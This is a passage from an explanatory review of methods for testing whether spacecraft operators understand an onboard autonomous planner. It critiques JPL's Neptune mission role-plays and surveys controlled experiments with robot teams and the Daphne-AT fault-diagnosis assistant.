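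Suppose the first operator in the ten-goal example gave goals 1 to 8 a 90 percent chance and goals 9 and 10 a 10 percent chance, while the second gave them 60 and 40 percent. Both were on the right side of 50 percent for six of the ten goals. The first operator scores (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, and the second scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Saying 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the first operator's score.

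Even an operator who understands the planner perfectly won't score zero if the planner's behaviour is uncertain. The next table shows the scores for a goal that the planner executes on 70 percent of flybys, depending on when a plume appears.

| Stated probability | Score if executed | Score if skipped | Average over many flybys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
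| 70 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The operator who was certain will probably get the best score on a single flyby, but the operator who said 70 percent, the true probability, will get the best average over many. Nobody can average less than 0.21 on this goal, so researchers should compare scores with that minimum. An operator's average exceeds it by the square of the error in their stated probability, so someone who says 90 percent averages 0.04 above the minimum. In a simulated mission, researchers can run the flyby thousands of times to find the true probability. On a real mission, they have only the simulator's estimate, which may be wrong.

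A poor score could also mean that an operator understands the planner but misjudges how often plumes appear. Researchers can rule this out by specifying when a plume appears. They might ask how many plume observations the spacecraft will make if a plume appears after 20 hours of recording. Under the original magnetometer goals, the answer is four, regardless of how common plumes are.

### Freezing the simulation

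The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests whether operators know what is happening at a particular moment. Mica Endsley developed it for simulated environments. Researchers occasionally pause the simulation, usually hide the displays, and ask questions whose answers they can check against the simulator. For a plume flyby, they might ask how much storage is free, why mapping stopped, and what the planner will do next.

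An operator who wrongly predicts the planner's next action when the simulation freezes may have a poor mental model or may not have noticed the storage level. Researchers can distinguish these by asking a similar question in a prediction test that supplies the storage level. An operator who answers that question correctly probably needs a better display, while one who gets both wrong probably needs a better understanding of the planner.

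Freezing a simulation and hiding the displays to ask questions suits pilots better than spacecraft operators. A pilot has to keep the situation in mind, but a downlink engineer can look up the storage level, even if it takes an hour. Hiding the displays could penalize a careful engineer for not memorizing something she would always check. It may be fairer to leave them on and record which telemetry she consults before answering. The questions also direct attention, so operators asked about storage will probably watch it more closely for the rest of the session.

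### Trust, workload and the feeling of agreement

Questionnaires are quick to administer, which is a large advantage when participants have little time. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how far they agree with statements about relying on the software. The answers are hard to interpret without a measure of how well the software deserves that trust. If a new display raises trust but not prediction accuracy, it may only have made the planner look more convincing. The wording of a question can also matter. According to the 2022 review, asking how trustworthy an AI is may itself make an operator more sceptical. Researchers can also record what people do, such as whether they approve a set of goals or insist on more simulations.

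The NASA Task Load Index is a widely used questionnaire for measuring workload. People rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. A lower rating is not always an improvement. Operators may report less effort because a tool has organized the telemetry well, or because they have stopped checking it.

Researchers can also ask team members whether they think they share an understanding. Van Rensburg and colleagues combined earlier questionnaires into a 20-item scale that covers equipment, how the work is done, interaction, the team's composition and timing. People can complete such a scale in a few minutes, and it works for many kinds of team. However, it can indicate a shared understanding that does not exist. For example, the two operators who were wrong about four goals in ten could truthfully report that they agreed completely.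 An earlier study that van Rensburg and colleagues cite found that actual similarity was associated with better performance, while perceived similarity was associated with team viability, roughly a team's ability to keep working together.

### Performance and recorded discussion

Good results in a simulated mission don't show that understanding is shared, because the planner can produce them for operators who don't understand it. In the magnetometer example, 70 percent of flybys have no plume, so a team that forgot to reserve storage would usually return everything the scientists wanted. Researchers would get a fairer measure by running the team's goals through thousands of simulated flybys and scoring the whole range of outcomes. They can also set tasks in which the planner can't compensate for the operators, such as finding the weak battery that the planner has worked around.

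Recordings of discussions can show how a team reached its answer. Researchers usually transcribe them and code the statements by theme. In a good design, at least two people code the statements separately, without knowing which tool the team used. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz propose looking for four kinds of discrepancy in team dialogue: unsupported beliefs, false beliefs, contradictions and omissions. They studied conversations between 20 two-person teams doing an object-identification task. In a flyby review, someone might assume without evidence that the camera reset, or two engineers might give different reasons for a gap in the map.

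Omissions are the hardest to interpret. If a team never mentions a flight rule, its members may be experienced and all know it, or new and all unaware of it. People may also agree aloud with a senior colleague while privately expecting something else. Cooke argues for testing the team as a group, because members' personalities and leadership then affect the answer as they do in real work. Researchers could have operators answer alone and then together, to see whether the group adopts the best prediction or the most confident one.

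Software might eventually detect misunderstandings from people's actions. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (2021) reports a method that found more than 75 percent of the cases in which team members' models differed. But the tasks were simulated, and that figure does not account for false alarms. Spacecraft operators also do much of their work by talking and reading, so the software would have fewer actions to analyse.

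### Measuring the software's side

An AI system's mental model is hard to define and hard to measure. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes a study of teams with different mixes of people and software agents. The researchers could not evaluate the agents' mental models, which limited what they learned.

An onboard planner is easier to study than most agents because researchers can run it on any case and read its forecasts. They can ask an operator how much storage will be free after mapping, then compare the answer with both the planner's forecast and the actual amount in the simulation. If the operator and the planner both predict 30 units and the actual amount is 20, comparing only their predictions would count a shared error as a success.

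The correct answers should come from the running code, because its documentation may be wrong. For example, an operator who knew about the premature "complete" reports on the ASTERIA satellite would lose marks if the researchers assumed that "complete" meant "finished". The code can't answer some questions, such as whether the planner should have given up part of the map. Those need a panel of scientists and engineers, and the score then shows how closely an operator agrees with the experts, who may be wrong.

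### Working with few experts

Mathieu and colleagues recruited 112 undergraduates, but operators are harder to recruit because few people have planned a deep-space flyby, and those who have are usually busy planning one. Castano and colleagues had six participants in their first role-play. Students can show whether a display is readable, but they lack the habits operators acquire from years of working with command sequences. A study of operators needs to test whether those habits lead to wrong expectations about the planner.

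In a repeated-measures design, each operator uses both displays, so researchers can compare the same person's scores on each. Suppose operators' underlying abilities on a prediction test have a standard deviation of 15 points, and one operator's score also varies by about 8 points from test to test. With eight operators split into two groups of four, one for each display, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 12 points. If all eight use both displays, the standard error is about 4 points, assuming the displays' effect doesn't vary much from person to person. Two separate groups would need about 36 operators each to be as precise.

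The disadvantage of having each operator use both displays is that operators carry over what they learn from the first to the second. An operator who has seen in the grouped outcomes that the spacecraft runs out of storage when a plume appears late will remember this when she uses the single timeline. Half the operators should therefore start with each display, and each session needs a different scenario. The researchers should also vary which scenario goes with which display, because an easier flyby could make one display look better. If the learning effect is strong, changing the order won't fully remove it, and only the operators' first sessions will give a clean comparison.

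Asking each operator more questions helps less than it seems to. If eight operators each predict ten goals, the study has 80 predictions from only eight people, and one misunderstanding can cause several errors. If researchers measure similarity within pairs, they have only four teams. A small study can still reveal a serious misunderstanding, but with eight people it can easily miss rare problems.

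### Retesting after an update

A high prediction score is evidence about one version of the software. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how people learn, over many interactions, when they can rely on an AI system's recommendations, and how an update can break those expectations. Suppose an operator correctly predicts a planner's choice in 36 of 40 yes-or-no cases, and an update then changes the choice in six of those 36. If she still expects the old choices, her score falls to 30, even if the update leads to better science.

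The researchers can run all 40 cases through both versions to find the six that changed. They can then train operators on those six and test them on new cases that depend on the same change, since reusing the original questions would mostly test memory. The new questions have to be about as difficult as the old ones for the scores to be comparable. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can estimate the difficulty of questions separately from the ability of the people answering them. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* applies it to people's perceptions of AI agents. The method usually needs far more respondents than a mission has operators, so researchers may have to calibrate the questions with students first.

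Operators' understanding can also decline without a software update. Lindley and colleagues describe teams that build a shared understanding and act on it, then have to rebuild it after their understanding diverges as the work changes. People also forget skills they don't practise, and on a mission to Neptune many of the original staff would leave during the years of cruise. Testing a few operators shortly before an update and again soon afterwards would help separate the effect of the new software from ordinary forgetting.

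## Role-play studies with mission staff at JPL

The JPL group has tested its tools on mission staff twice, each time in a role-play of the invented Neptune mission. In the first, which Castano and colleagues described in a paper they posted in November 2021, six people planned a flyby of Triton and then worked out what the spacecraft had done. The second, which JPL reported in 2022, covered two flybys. The group later wrote that its role-play had "largely validated" the tools and shown that operators could confidently interpret the planner's decisions.

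### Design simulation

JPL calls this kind of role-play a design simulation. Mission staff take the jobs they would have on a future mission, receive its data in order, and hold its meetings using mock-ups of the tools. Erin Murphy, a designer who worked on the first study, had helped JPL develop the method with the Mars 2020 mission between 2013 and 2018. The method grew out of "user enactments", in which people act out scenes with a product that does not yet exist so that designers can watch how they react. JPL extended the idea to the work of a whole operations team.

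The method lets mission staff discover that a meeting comes too late, or that a screen lacks a number somebody needs, while changes are still easy to make. Castano and colleagues described their version as lightweight and qualitative. They wanted general principles that later missions could adapt, so they did not try to settle one detailed way of operating the spacecraft.

The researchers asked three questions. How would scientists react to possible conflicts over resources? Would operators trust and accept a plan whose outcome they could not know in advance? After the flyby, would operators feel confident that they had correctly reconstructed what the spacecraft did and whether it was safe? All three questions concern people's reactions, so a study could answer them fully without showing that anyone understood the planner.

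### Six people, three days and a camera reset

Four of the six participants came from JPL flight projects. They played an instrument and investigation scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. The other two, an investigation scientist and the autonomy engineer, belonged to the project team and already knew the scenario. Before the role-play, the researchers introduced everyone to the mission, the onboard software and the tools.

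The three-day study had three parts: setting goals, running detailed simulations before uplink, and analysing the downlink. The tools were click-through prototypes, prepared screens with no working software behind them. A facilitator operated them, and participants had to say what they wanted to see. The researchers encouraged participants to step out of their roles and comment on the process, and had them answer survey questions in a journal each day.

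The story opened with telemetry from an earlier flyby that showed an unexpected plume. The researchers guided the team towards follow-up observations, which conflicted with observations already in the plan. The plume might be gone by then, so the researchers also guided the team towards a conditional goal, under which the spacecraft would image the plume only if its detector found it again.

After the simulated uplink, the spacecraft found the plume and imaged it. Castano and colleagues then had the camera reset during the flyby. Of the features in the original plan, the spacecraft imaged only the lower-priority one. They intended this surprise to test the operators' trust.

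Afterwards the researchers transcribed the recordings, compiled the journal answers, and grouped related observations to identify themes, which they called preliminary. They reported that participants generally used the tools successfully and completed their operations tasks.

### Arguing over probabilities

One finding was that the tools revealed a possible outcome too late. The team assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three observations the scientists wanted, and debated which to favour. The early screens gave only a rough estimate of how the plan would turn out. The detailed results, which covered 10,000 simulated flybys, then showed that the spacecraft had made all three observations in 2 percent of them. One scientist pointed out that a real team might have spent a month on "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing".

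That remark persuaded Castano and colleagues that teams should see more simulation results at the start of a negotiation. Only 100 runs would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one such flyby. The scientists could then look at what made it possible and try to make it more likely.

A reader can't tell from the transcript whether the scientist who made this remark understood what a 2 percent chance implied. The spacecraft would still have missed at least one observation on 98 flybys out of 100, so the ranking and the argument would still have mattered. The scientist may only have meant that the discussion should start from the odds. Castano and colleagues treated the comment purely as feedback on the timing of the information.

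In another episode, a scientist agreed to add an observation that the onboard software made possible, which lowered the chance of completing the scientist's own observation from almost 100 percent to 70 percent. The scientist felt that the change had compromised the original observation. The team discussed several compromises, including ways to relax the plan without using the autonomy. The scientist would have "pushed harder" if there had been any sign that the original targets were very important and that the mission could not image them again.

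The 70 percent figure leaves out much of what this scientist needed to know. If the new observation depends on a plume, and the original one is certain when no plume appears, the planner could produce the same 70 percent in very different ways.

| How often the plume appears | Original observation completed when it does | Original observation completed overall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of flybys | Never | 70 percent |
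| 60 percent of flybys | Half the time | 70 percent |
| 90 percent of flybys | Two times in three | 70 percent |

In the first row, the planner always drops the original observation to observe the plume, and in the last row it usually fits both in. A scientist who imagines the first case would ask for a different priority, while one who imagines the last might ask for a slightly shorter plume observation. These numbers are invented. The published account does not record which situation the participants thought they were in, or whether the two scientists imagined the same one.

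Some participants also objected to the probabilities themselves. The simulations relied on models of poorly understood parts of the solar system, and some scientists found it somewhat arbitrary, and potentially contentious, to set priorities that way. The mission planner dismissed the concern, saying "Such is planning". The autonomy engineer suggested that the team could improve the models as the mission went on.

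This objection deserves more weight than it got. On a conventional mission, a scientist who loses an observation can at least see which activity took its time or power. Here, a scientist's observation could become 30 percentage points less likely because of a colleague's guess about how many plumes Triton has. If the guess is poor, the drop is an artefact, but it still affects the negotiation.

### Ranking observations instead of cutting them

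The role-play team put everything the scientists wanted into the plan, rather than negotiating cuts until it fitted. They then ranked the observations and argued about how likely each one was to happen. The autonomy engineer said that the "highest priority things will almost certainly happen" and the lowest almost certainly will not, with the cut-off unknown until the model runs and, ultimately, until the spacecraft flies.

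The priority ranking is a good start for predicting the planner, but it failed to predict what happened in the study's own scenario. After the camera reset, the spacecraft returned the lower-priority of the original features and missed the one ranked above it. A participant who had learned that the ranking decides what happens would have had trouble explaining that flyby. Most likely, the reset took up the time when the higher-priority feature was in view, in which case the planner did nothing wrong. Castano and colleagues do not report how the participants interpreted this.

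### Working from the timeline

Before uplink, participants checked the summary of all the simulated outcomes for cases that came close to a resource limit or in which goals happened at unusual times. They then opened individual plans to see how these cases arose. One scientist said that switching between the two views gave hints about whether a plan was running into a time or power limit, and therefore what to change. The team had only a few groups of outcomes to examine. Castano and colleagues expected more complicated plans to produce about 20 groups, which would need better grouping than the prototype offered.

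Participants worked mostly from the timelines and made little use of the task network graph. The autonomy engineer reported doing almost all of the analysis with the timeline, the short warning messages and the resource plots. Castano and colleagues thought timelines were enough for a plan this simple, but that a complicated plan might also need the graph.

Another explanation is that timelines were familiar, because conventional missions use them too. The choice of view matters for a mental model because a timeline shows when the planner did something in one run, whereas the graph shows the conditions under which it will do it. An operator who studies only timelines may do well on cases that resemble the simulated runs and badly on others. The autonomy engineer is also a poor guide to what other people need, because someone who already knows the planner's rules can read them into a timeline.

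During downlink analysis, participants compared the telemetry with the groups of predictions that matched the goals the spacecraft had achieved, much as they would on a conventional mission. One engineer suggested that if the records of the planner's decisions were lost or delayed, operators could cycle through the predictions to get a sense of what the planner had chosen before they learned "the real answer". The engineer rightly regarded such a reconstruction as provisional, since several predictions may fit the telemetry that arrived.

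### Two flybys and several faults

The 2021 paper outlined plans for a harder test with larger task networks, several conflicting science objectives and more than one cycle of uplink and downlink. JPL summarised the follow-up on two posters in 2022. Castano and colleagues described the role-play briefly in their 2023 paper, and Rossi, Stegun Vaquero and colleagues (2023) described it in detail in *Workflows, user interfaces, and algorithms for operations of autonomous spacecraft*.

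The follow-up was more demanding. JPL's uplink poster describes two complete cycles with competing goals for plumes, storms, gravity and magnetic fields. The downlink poster reports eight scientists and operators, two simulated Triton flybys and two full sessions of downlink analysis. Conflicts between goals and between instruments led the planner to schedule activities in unintuitive ways, and participants had several onboard faults to investigate. The researchers tried out separate screens for autonomy, data management, power and instrument engineers.

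The second flyby improved the study because a wrong diagnosis from the first could carry over into the next set of goals, as it would on a mission. The unintuitive schedules were also a good test of mental models, since someone with only a vague idea of the planner would probably get them wrong.

According to both posters, the tools supported the necessary tasks and helped users gain trust in the autonomy. JPL called the exercise high-fidelity, which must refer to the role-play rather than the prototype screens, since in 2022 JPL still planned to connect the screens to the software behind them.

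By 2023 the project had also drawn up general findings, without tying each one to a particular session. JPL concluded that downlink engineers need a deep understanding of the onboard software and the uplink team's intent, and that context helps them build the mental models they need to answer "why". It also recommended that flight and ground software developers work closely together, so that the spacecraft sends the telemetry that downlink analysis needs. For uplink, JPL advised missions to train staff on the autonomy early, which suggests that the developers did not expect good screens alone to give operators an accurate picture of the planner.

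### Did anyone check the answers?

The group's claims grew stronger over time. In 2021 it called its findings preliminary and "broadly favorable". By 2023 Castano and colleagues wrote that the role-play had largely validated their approach, because participants had commanded the spacecraft effectively and could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions".

"Confidently" is an odd basis for this claim. The researchers planted the faults and knew the correct explanation of each, so they could have counted how many participants found it. The first paper, the posters and the 2023 summary of the role-play don't include such a count. If Rossi and colleagues made one, the summaries leave out the result that would best support their conclusion.

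The camera reset shows why a count would matter. After that flyby, a participant might have explained the missing feature in at least three ways, and each would have called for a different response.

| Explanation of the missing feature | Sensible response before the next flyby |
|---|---|
| The camera was resetting while the feature was in view | Investigate the reset and request the observation again |
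| Someone entered the priorities in the wrong order | Correct the task network |
| The planner does not follow the priorities | Stop relying on the ranking, or find the bug |

Someone could be completely confident in any of these views. The third would be especially harmful, because the team would distrust a planner that had behaved properly.

The 2021 findings also do not report whether participants trusted the planner more or less after losing the higher-priority feature, although the reset was there to test trust. JPL reports that users gained trust in the second study, but the posters give no measurements from before or after the study, and do not show whether the planner's behaviour justified that trust. Participants might have come to trust the planner because they understood it better, or because they spent several days with friendly colleagues who had built the tools and could answer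 their questions.

### What the tools competed against

No participant in the first study planned the same flyby with a command sequence, or with the planner but without the new tools. Castano and colleagues wanted to compare the new process with operators' strong expectations from conventional missions, but participants made that comparison mentally. This can show what felt unfamiliar to them, but not whether they understood the planner better with the grouped predictions than they would have with one timeline and a good briefing.

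The two studies don't work as a controlled comparison either, because JPL changed the scenario, the number of flybys and the tools between them, so a better result in the second could have several causes. The researchers could have compared participants' diagnoses on the first and second flybys of the second study to see whether they were learning how the planner behaves, but none of the summaries reports such a comparison.

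### Insiders and the facilitator

The two project members in the first study may have made the task look easier than it was, since the other participants could ask them for help. If the two knew about the reset in advance, they explained it from memory rather than by diagnosing it.

The presence of project members among the participants also affects how to read the findings. The autonomy engineer, one of these insiders, made the fullest statements about timelines and ranking. Several other remarks come from "one scientist". Only two of the six participants played scientists, and one of them was from the project, so each of those remarks has a fair chance of coming from someone who helped develop the approach. The paper also reports that "some" scientists wanted detailed predictions earlier, which can hardly mean more than two people.

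The facilitator had a subtler influence. Participants had to ask for each screen aloud, so the researchers learned what information they wanted and why. Some requests exposed data that the designers had left out. But the facilitator also knew the tools well, so a participant who asked to see "the bad cases" would get a sensible screen even if they would never have found the right filter themselves. Colleagues give each other the same kind of help when a request is vague, but operators working alone with the software would not have it. The arrangement also hides how long the tools take to use and which mistakes people make with them.

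The researchers also guided participants to the conditional goal for the plume, so the study does not show that participants could have written it unaided. Writing such a goal is among the hardest steps for a real uplink team. The screens were prepared in advance, so a badly worded goal could not have led to a bad flyby in the study.

JPL's project page lists a team entirely from the laboratory, and 15 of the 17 people who wrote the detailed paper on the second study had also written the paper on the first. The group that designed the tools also chose the scenarios, ran the first exercise, supplied a third of its participants and sorted its transcripts into themes. Small research projects often work this way, and it doesn't mean that anyone distorted the results. But participants may be reluctant to criticise a design in front of the colleague who made it, and designers can easily mistake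 a lukewarm comment for approval.

### Six successes out of six

Even if all six participants had correctly explained the planner's decisions, the result would have been compatible, by the usual 95 percent standard, with a failure rate of up to 39 percent among all operators. This assumes that the participants were a random sample of operators and worked independently. At a 39 percent failure rate, each participant would have a 61 percent chance of success, and all six would succeed with a probability of 0.61⁶, or about 5 percent.

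The general formula for the highest compatible failure rate after *n* successes and no failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Participants, all successful | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53 percent |
| 6 | 39 percent |
| 8 | 31 percent |
| 29 | 10 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |

The first row fits the 2021 study better, because two of the six participants already knew the scenario. The eight people in the follow-up lower the upper limit on the failure rate only to 31 percent. If they were divided evenly among the four kinds of engineer JPL had built screens for, about two people used each screen, and two successes out of two are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 percent.

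All of these figures make the studies' evidence look stronger than it is. Castano and colleagues report that participants in general completed their tasks, which is weaker evidence than six separate successes. The participants also worked together, so one person who understood the planner could have made up for others who did not. If they are counted as a single team that succeeded once, the result is compatible with a failure rate of 95 percent among teams.

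The studies are too small to distinguish a tool that nearly everyone can use from one that confuses a third of its users. The true rate of misunderstanding could be close to zero, so these results don't imply that four operators in ten would misunderstand the planner.

### In defence of small early studies

Castano and colleagues could reply, largely correctly, that they were not trying to estimate a failure rate. Finding a problem takes far fewer people than showing that there are none. If a flaw troubles one operator in three, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one of six independent participants will run into it. The chance falls to 26 percent for a flaw that troubles one in 20, but designers most need to fix the common flaws first.

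A controlled experiment in 2021 would also have been premature, because it would have measured how well people understood the planner through screens that the designers were about to change. And an experiment can test only what its designers think to ask about. A multiple-choice test would probably not have revealed that scientists argue differently when they rank observations instead of cutting them, or that a 2 percent chance could upset a negotiation that had started without it. Those findings came from having experienced people argue in something like their usual roles.

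The results also fed into later designs. In 2022 Vaquero and colleagues described a process that lets teams predict outcomes both while entering goals and after settling on them. The scientist who complained about late information had asked for something very similar. JPL also added competing goals and a second cycle of operations, as it had planned.

This defence works much better for the studies' findings than for the word "validated". Engineers do use that word for checking that a system suits its intended users, and having mission staff attempt their jobs with a mock-up is a reasonable way to begin. The role-plays support the workflow in that sense, since experienced staff could follow the steps and nobody reported that a necessary job was missing. But a mission manager who reads that the tools are validated, and that operators can interpret the planner, could easily conclude that someone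 has already tested the operators' understanding and that the mission doesn't need to.

The researchers could have tested participants' understanding of the planner with little extra work, since participants in the first study already wrote in a journal every day. Before the group discussed the flyby, they could have asked each participant to write down why the higher-priority feature was missing and what the planner would do if the camera reset an hour later. Six people were too few for a reliable failure rate, but two or three wrong answers would have been a clear warning.

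## Controlled experiments in simulated space missions

Other research groups have also simulated space missions, and they ran the kind of comparison that the JPL role-plays lacked. Their participants worked with robots or diagnostic software rather than an onboard planner, and most could question or correct the machine within seconds.

### Robots that share a model with each other

In the 2020 experiment by Felix Gervits and colleagues, one person worked with robots to keep a simulated spaceship running. The researchers compared robots that shared a model with each other to robots that did not. The robots with a shared model pooled their records of which parts of the ship were working and of each robot's current goals.

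Teams with these robots performed better and worked more efficiently. Edgar, Aygun and colleagues explain in *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, a follow-up from Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University, that robots without a common record may patrol the same area and give the person the same report twice, so two robots achieve little more than one. A spacecraft benefits similarly from sharing data between machines when its plume detector and planner work from the same estimate of its state, but its operators may still not know what it will do next.

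Edgar and colleagues gave all their robots the shared model and varied how much the robots said unprompted. Reactive robots patrolled silently and spoke only when asked. Active robots also reported damage. Proactive robots reported damage, asked whether to repair the worst of it, and reminded the person of unfinished steps that he or she had agreed to.

The researchers recruited 28 people at their university and analysed the results of 23. Each participant wore a virtual reality headset and completed three seven-minute trials in random order, one with each kind of robot. The ship had three wings, each with 24 power tubes that gradually failed. The participant had to turn a failing tube off, a robot had to repair it, and the participant then had to turn it back on. A tube not repaired within 90 seconds was lost. Meanwhile, a rover outside the ship reported rock formations at unpredictable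 times, and the participant had to mark them on a map in the central room.

| Average result | Reactive robots | Active robots | Proactive robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 21 percent | 25 percent | 36 percent |
| Time to repair a tube | 183 seconds | 178 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Self-rated workload | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Teams made more repairs with proactive robots than with reactive ones, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024). The repair times largely repeat that result, because the researchers counted every unrepaired tube as taking 200 seconds. Active robots told people much more about the state of the ship than reactive robots did, but the difference in performance was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.73). Performance improved clearly only when the robots also started repairs themselves and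 people only had to answer yes or no. People in such a team can therefore perform better without understanding more.

The experiment did not test that understanding. Participants rated their own situation awareness after the last trial, so they had to compare three similar trials from memory. The flat scores are therefore weak evidence on whether proactive robots make people less aware of the ship, as the researchers had feared.

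They also reported that people's pupils, which widen under mental effort, widened less with active and proactive robots. The published statistics match an analysis that treats all 900 pupil readings, 20 from each of 15 people's three trials, as independent. Readings from the same person in the same trial are not independent, so the analysis overstates how certain the difference is. The paper adds that taking more readings only makes the result more significant, but with this method more readings would do the same for any chance difference between the trials.

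These robots went further than JPL's design by including in their shared record what they had told the person, and when. If one robot reported a damaged tube and another passed it 15 seconds later, the second robot did not report it, because the software assumed that the person already knew. After 35 seconds, or if the tube was close to failing, it repeated the warning. This is a very simple model of what a teammate knows. A spacecraft could keep a similar record of what it has sent to Earth and use it to choose which decisions still need explaining. But a person may not have taken in everything that the software has recorded telling them.

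### An assistant for life-support faults

Diagnosing a fault in a space habitat is more like downlink analysis than repairing tubes is, because the person has to interpret sensor readings. Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant from Texas A&M University, does part of this work for astronauts who cannot get quick help from mission control. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva et al., 2022) describes it as support for handling faults in the life-support system. When a reading such as the oxygen level leaves its normal range, Daphne-AT alerts the crew, suggests causes and shows the repair procedure.

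The team first tested the virtual assistant Daphne-AT in a laboratory with 12 participants. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan et al., 2022) reports that each person worked in a virtual model of a NASA habitat and had five faults to resolve with the assistant and five without it. According to Texas A&M Engineering, the participants were graduate students, and with the assistant they resolved more faults in less time and with less mental effort.

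The students' overall situation awareness did not change significantly, but their ratings improved on two parts of the questionnaire, the demands on their attention and their understanding of the situation. These are self-ratings about the life-support system, so they don't show whether the students understood how Daphne-AT reached its suggestions. Resolving the fault doesn't show this either, since a student could have done so just by following a correct suggestion.

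The team then tested the assistant in the habitat that the virtual model copied, NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) in Houston, where crews of four live for 45 days at a time. The crews included engineers, pilots and other professionals. Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long these crews took to resolve faults. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, thinks training and experience explain part of the contrast, since the professionals had more time with the assistant and more chances to resolve different faults.

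Selva's explanation is plausible, but the two settings differed in other ways, including the isolation. The null result also does not rule out a real benefit. Texas A&M Engineering reports eight crews in HERA, while *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) covers 16 people from four missions. If those 16 people each worked with and without the assistant, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

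Josan also compared the two groups' trust in the assistant, using a standard questionnaire.

| Participants | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| HERA, working alone | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, working as a crew of four | 30.60 | 3.14 |

The HERA crews trusted the assistant less than the students did when they worked alone, but the gap of 4.7 points has a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Even a clear gap would be ambiguous, since experienced people might trust the assistant less because they had noticed its mistakes or because they were used to relying on themselves.

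### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Two later experiments with the same assistant varied its explanations. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, randomly assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations of its recommendations and one without. With explanations, people performed better and reported more trust, situation awareness and confidence in their answers.

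The assistant's accuracy affected people's performance, workload and confidence, but it had no significant effect on their trust. If people had judged the assistant by its record, they should have trusted the inaccurate version less. The design was much better at detecting the effect of explanations than the effect of accuracy, because all 30 people had sessions with and without explanations but each met only one level of accuracy. With ten people at each level, a comparison of two levels would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in trust only if the difference were about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The result suggests that trust may not follow accuracy, but a larger study could overturn it.

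The gain in performance doesn't prove that people understood the assistant better either. Suppose an operator and an assistant disagree about 40 faults, and one of them is right each time. The operator can't tell which, and switches to the assistant's answer 50 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. A convincing explanation that adds no useful information raises that rate to 80 percent. If the assistant is right in more than half of the disagreements, the operator will get more faults right on average without understanding the assistant any better.

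| Assistant right in | Correct answers, switching 50 percent of the time | Correct answers, switching 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 disagreements | 20 | 14 |
| 20 of 40 disagreements | 20 | 20 |
| 30 of 40 disagreements | 20 | 26 |

Merely persuading operators to follow a good assistant looks like improving their judgement. If the assistant is mediocre, persuasion raises reliance without improving accuracy, and if it is poor, persuasion does harm. Researchers can detect this by separately scoring the cases in which the assistant is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment on drone security, records each operator's decision before and after seeing the system's output. It measures how often operators correct their own mistakes after good advice and how often they keep a correct judgement despite bad advice.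 In the example, persuasion raises the first rate from 50 to 80 percent and lowers the second from 50 to 20 percent. The 2025 results for Daphne-AT cover whole sessions, so they combine cases of good and bad advice.

In a military experiment outside spaceflight, operators who could see an agent's reasoning were less complacent, but further information that created ambiguity made them more complacent, worsened their performance and made their trust in the agent less appropriate. In a second military experiment, access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency.

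The second Daphne experiment is more relevant to spacecraft because ambiguity is normal in downlink analysis. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) asked people to diagnose faults whose causes were either fairly clear or very uncertain. In one session the assistant described the likelihood of each cause in words, and in the other it gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the fuller explanations were particularly effective in those cases.

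For the earlier plume example, this suggests that operators would do better with the full table of probabilities than with the verdict "probably no plume". But the fuller version differed in both its numbers and its justifications, so the improvement may have come from either or both. This matters to a spacecraft team because a probability takes a few bytes to send, while the evidence behind it may take thousands. The study also measured trust, reliance, satisfaction and confidence. Of its measures, correct fault diagnosis is the closest to a test of understanding, though it again concerns the fault more than the assistant.

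People can also learn how reliable software is by watching it, but this takes many cases. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* had participants look for troop movements in satellite data with a simulated classifier. The classifier was right 67 percent of the time in one condition and 84 percent in the other, and the researchers did not tell participants these figures. Participants could accept each classification or review it, which showed them three pieces of the data and a statement of the system's confidence.

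If someone watched both versions classify different images and learned the right answer each time, the less reliable version would have a 39 percent chance of doing at least as well as the better one after five images each, and still about a 14 percent chance after 20. A Neptune team might see only a handful of flybys a year and would not always learn what the right choice had been. That would be too little experience to show how far to rely on the planner, so the team would have to get most of its evidence from simulations.

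*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares several types of explanation in a changing simulation. It measures performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Of these, only situation awareness might include how well participants can predict what the software will do next. Participants could prefer an explanation that does not improve their predictions.

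### Astronauts directing robots on the ground

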